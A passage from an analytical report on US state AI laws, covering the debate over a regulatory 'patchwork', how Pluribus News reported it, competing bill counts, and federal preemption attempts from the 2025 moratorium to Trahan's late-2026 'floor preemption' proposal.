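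The costs are no better known. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) told Colorado on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the costs of its rules. The Chamber has a reason to stress this gap because it wants at least twelve months before the duties apply. Its request for figures is still fair, but a study of costs alone would leave out any benefits.

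Some newer laws require companies to report data. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires operators to file annual reports, which can include measures of how well their safeguards work. The law leaves those measures to the attorney general, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office is writing rules partly to settle what the reports must contain. California and New York will collect reports of serious incidents involving frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials will need to interpret the totals carefully, since a rise could mean more accidents or better reporting.

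Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under state supervision, come closest to actual experiments, though they test the product more than the regulation. Utah has signed its first agreement under a 2024 law, and Texas and Delaware created sandboxes in 2025.

Researchers will have a better opportunity to compare state laws from 1 January 2027, when Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's law covers one that materially influences the outcome. Unlike Colorado, California exempts many smaller businesses. Researchers could compare how often people in each state challenge a decision and how often a human reverses it.

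The comparison will work only if companies treat people in the two states differently. Many will find it cheaper to adopt one procedure for both, and Crenshaw urged Colorado to bring its rules closer to those of other states. Uniform rules would make compliance cheaper but would also remove the differences that make a comparison possible.

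## How did Pluribus News treat the objection that state laws create a patchwork?

Companies object to the same differences between state laws that would let researchers compare them. They say 50 legislatures writing separate AI rules will produce a patchwork, and many want Congress to preempt those rules. Pluribus News repeatedly quoted people making this objection, but usually late in an article. It gave the objection the most prominence when a governor raised it.

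### The case against 50 sets of rules

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raised the patchwork objection before a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025). He warned that AI development would suffer if the country had dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI, or of a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". Some bills also define artificial intelligence itself differently. A company selling the same software nationwide would have to work out in each state whether the law covered it, and whether it counted as a developer, deployer, distributor or integrator.

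State laws can also impose conflicting duties. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, compares three state laws on AI and therapy. Nevada and Illinois generally prohibit AI in mental health care except for administrative tasks such as scheduling. Utah gives makers of therapy chatbots a legal defense if they test the product, manage its risks and keep it under oversight. A chatbot that is lawful in Utah could therefore be unlawful in Nevada or Illinois.

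Small firms have the most to fear from a patchwork because they have no legal department to track different state laws. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate by the economist Will Rinehart that a California rule on automated decisions would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. That is a lot for a start-up, but it covers only one state's rule. The patchwork objection depends on how much a second and third state would add to the cost, which could be very little if their rules were similar.

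Laws on frontier models apply directly only to large developers. Engine argues that the laws still hurt start-ups that build products on those models, because developers worried about liability may restrict access.

Thierer's last complaint was about the influence of large states. California was considering almost 50 AI measures and New York more than 130, and he said that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Companies everywhere would have to follow the strictest rule. This is a reasonable complaint about democracy, but it is hard to reconcile with his others. If every company follows California's rules, each has one standard to meet, however strict, instead of a confusing set of 50.

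How much a patchwork matters depends on the law. A company that reports every serious frontier-model incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's longer one. The maker of a therapy chatbot could also follow the strictest state's rule, but only by withdrawing the product everywhere, including from states that allow it, such as Utah.

### Who makes the objection, and where

Governor Jared Polis made the objection in the letter he published when he signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024, writing that a patchwork of state laws could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". Pluribus News reported his reservations in the second paragraph of its story and his warning about a patchwork in the fourth.

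The article said Polis had called for federal regulation, which understated his request. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes more of his letter, including his wish for the federal government to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". Federal regulation can coexist with state law, but preemption could have overridden the law Polis was signing.

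A year later he went further and backed a proposed moratorium on state laws like the first-of-its-kind one he had signed. His office told the Reason Foundation that he supported "pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write a national policy.

Near the end of the same article, Craig Albright, vice president of the Software Alliance, an industry group, asked Congress to legislate and urged state leaders to aim for "consistency and workability" in the meantime. According to a note at the bottom, the outlet had updated the story to add Polis's signature and comments, so in the earlier version the argument for a national rule would have first appeared with Albright. The software vendor Workday wanted consistency through state laws instead. It congratulated Polis and hoped that other states would align with Colorado.

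In May 2024, however, Colorado's problem was that it had acted alone. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Robert Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney on identical bills for Colorado and Connecticut. An official of the trade group TechNet feared that Colorado would become an island of regulation. Governor Ned Lamont's veto threat had killed the Connecticut bill. A year later, Lamont said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", a remark Thierer quoted to Congress. Lamont may have had good reasons to dislike the bill, but his veto threat had stopped two states from adopting the same rules.

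Industry got less space in the June 2025 article on Republican state lawmakers who opposed the moratorium. The moratorium's supporters appeared only in the last two of about 26 paragraphs. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a tech industry group that has sued states over their technology laws, said that a pause would give Congress room to develop "clear, consistent and nationwide policies". The article never used the word "patchwork". It covered a press conference held by opponents, so some imbalance was natural, but readers learned the moratorium's terms and heard from several critics before they reached any reason to support it.

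Thierer spoke to the outlet as the 2026 legislative sessions approached. Pluribus News' *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* opened with more than a dozen new bills prompted by fears that chatbots deceive consumers, harm children or pose as therapists. In remarks that the R Street Institute reposted, Thierer predicted a "crazy-quilt of conflicting and confusing chatbot policies". He also expected First Amendment lawsuits that would take years to resolve. The therapy laws suggest that a patchwork had already begun to form.

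Pluribus News was fair to the objection in that it quoted capable people making it. But its articles on the Colorado law, the moratorium and the working group give no example of two state laws that a company would find hard to follow at the same time, and no account from a small firm of its costs. Without such details, a reader might dismiss the objection as a lobbyist's slogan.

### The lawmakers' reply

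Maroney wanted the working group to address the complaint he had heard "loud and clear" by agreeing on common definitions. Pluribus News reported this near the end of its October 2024 article on the group.

This answers the problem of definitions well. Thierer proposed something similar, except that he wanted federal standards bodies to lead the work. The approach deals less well with differences in legal duties, because two states can define a therapy chatbot identically and one can still ban it while the other permits it.

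Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who co-chairs Future Caucus's AI task force, brought up the patchwork concern himself when Pluribus News asked about preemption. "That's why we're coming together," he said, so that states could share best practices and adopt them across the country. The interviewer pointed out that Texas and Utah preferred a lighter touch, while many Democratic states wanted duties for both developers and deployers. Fiefia replied that the line between protecting consumers and promoting innovation would be hard to find.

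His task force can recommend a best practice but can't make a legislature adopt it. His co-chair, Monique Priestley, who disagrees with him about whom to regulate, blamed "lobbying and messaging" for setting the two sides against each other.

### Wilson on the industry's lobbying

Reid Wilson was also suspicious of the lobbying. On Todd's podcast in June 2025, he said that OpenAI, Meta and Google were spending heavily, mostly against state AI bills, through "interesting cutouts", such as a liberal tech group in California and a conservative one in Texas. Todd suggested that the groups' money came from the same source, and Wilson agreed. Wilson added that libertarian groups would sue once something passed. When asked who was on the other side, he named privacy and good-government groups such as Common Cause, but no rival industry.

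Wilson did not identify the liberal and conservative groups, so his listeners couldn't check the pairing. Later reporting supports his general point. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) described the same three companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. It also listed Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as members of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lobbies in the states.

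A company that cared only about consistency would welcome a second state copying the first, as Workday did, but one that fights every new bill, including the copies, probably wants fewer rules as well as more uniform ones. A company's motives don't settle whether 50 rules are costly, though.

### What do the bill counts show?

Both sides rely on large totals. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a government affairs firm that tracks legislation, counted 1,136 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 136 enacted, about 12 percent. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted 260 AI bills introduced and 22 passed in data from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

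The Brookings count stopped on 27 June, before California's governor signed the state's main AI laws that autumn, while MultiState's ran to November. The different end dates partly explain the gap in enacted laws, but they explain little of the gap in introductions, because MultiState had already counted more than 1,000 bills by June. Most of that gap must come from what each tracker counted as an AI bill. MultiState included study committees, budget items, driverless cars, facial recognition and "right to compute" laws that limit regulation. The Brookings list was narrower, and perhaps incomplete. It showed no laws signed in 2025 on sexual images made or shared without consent, although Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas said in June 2025 that she had signed one on deepfake pornography.

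MultiState's 12 percent figure is also approximate. The firm counted New York's paired House and Senate bills as two when they were introduced but as one when they became law, which makes the success rate look lower than it was.

The same large number of bills has been used to support opposite arguments. In its moratorium article, Pluribus News cited MultiState's figure of more than 1,000 bills to show that states had moved to regulate AI. Three months later, Thierer cited more than 1,000 pending bills as evidence that a confusing patchwork was a real danger. By then, many of those bills were dead because nearly all legislatures had adjourned. In March 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 bills and of 50 states going "in fifty different directions".

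The total is poor evidence for either claim, since most of these laws require little of private companies. Of the 136 enacted in 2025, MultiState found that 110 placed no mandate on private developers or deployers. Sixty-five dealt with deepfakes, usually by punishing the person who misused the tool. Only 26 imposed duties on companies that build or use AI, and 15 of those each applied only to deployers in one narrow field, such as health insurance or food delivery.

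Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, extended this analysis for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. He examined 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, or 12 percent, had rules specifically for developers or deployers. Twelve states, including some run by Republicans, had passed those 33 laws. He concluded that states had similar concerns, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and that their laws could serve as a template for Congress.

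His count refutes the idea that companies face 1,200 sets of rules. It gives less support to the claim of consensus. Almost everyone favors transparency and safety, but two states that favor both can still require different disclosures. Hayden acknowledges in a footnote that bills define "high risk" differently, which was Thierer's first complaint. A simple count also gives a California law the same weight as one from a state that AI companies could leave without losing much business.

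In January 2026, Dean W. Ball reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. He had previously pointed out that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless, but he wrote that substantive bills now covered liability, pricing algorithms, chatbots, child safety and more, with several competing approaches to each subject. There were too many for him to follow as closely as he once had.

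Hayden counted laws passed by the end of 2025, while Ball described bills filed for 2026, so they can both be right. Most bills fail, so Ball's warning is more about conflicts that might arise than ones companies already face. But a start-up planning a product has to consider next year's rules, which Hayden's reassuring figures don't cover.

### How Washington responded

The moratorium was the first serious attempt to stop the patchwork. The House passed a version in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's revision, which Pluribus News described in detail, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems that operate beyond one state. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI or imposed no substantive requirements.

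States that refused would lose access to federal broadband money. The sponsors tied the AI rule to broadband funding because they were using a budget procedure that requires provisions to affect spending. The Senate parliamentarian asked them to make clear that only $500 million in new funding was at stake, not the whole $42.5 billion program.

The moratorium contained no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Bos argued that it would give Congress time to write some, but it would also have removed much of the industry's reason to ask for them.

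Wilson expected the provision to fail. When Todd said that it was "definitely going away", Wilson replied, "I would imagine so," and cited the outcry from the states, including the letter from state legislators in both parties. The episode came out on 26 June, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

He was right about the result and at least partly right about the cause. Engine attributes the moratorium's collapse to Democrats and populist Republicans, and finally to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who abandoned a compromise she had reached with its champion, Ted Cruz. Blackburn had a state law to defend, since Tennessee had passed one in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations. But the lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz had given up by then and voted to remove the provision himself.

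In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. Trump declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Congress left preemption out of the annual defense bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order.

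The order required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband funds, reviving a penalty the Senate had just rejected. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

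Butler is right that an order cannot repeal a statute, but the administration could still frighten legislators. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee lawmakers gutted a frontier-model bill after the White House intervened. A Missouri bill on AI liability ran into trouble because the state might lose $900 million in broadband money. The White House was more tolerant of child protection rules for chatbots, the subject on which Thierer had predicted the crazy quilt.

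In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would preempt state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new federal agency to write rules. The industry approved, but Congress had no consensus. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law already preempts measures like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had repealed its original law in May.

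Meanwhile, two members of the House, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, were working on a compromise. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill as written would do more harm than good.

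In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast explains that it would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the bill would preempt states in the areas where they had done the most to lead. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no vote on it.

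After the Democrats won the House, Trahan changed her approach and on 19 November proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. This would reassure states that want to go further than Congress. It would help companies that object to a patchwork much less, because they would still have to follow every stricter state law, and someone would have to decide which laws counted as stricter.

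At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempted state AI laws. A federal ceiling would give companies the uniformity they want, but Democrats from states with stronger laws would have to give up those laws. A federal floor would suit those Democrats better, but Trump has asked for a single national standard and can veto a bill that lets states set stricter rules.
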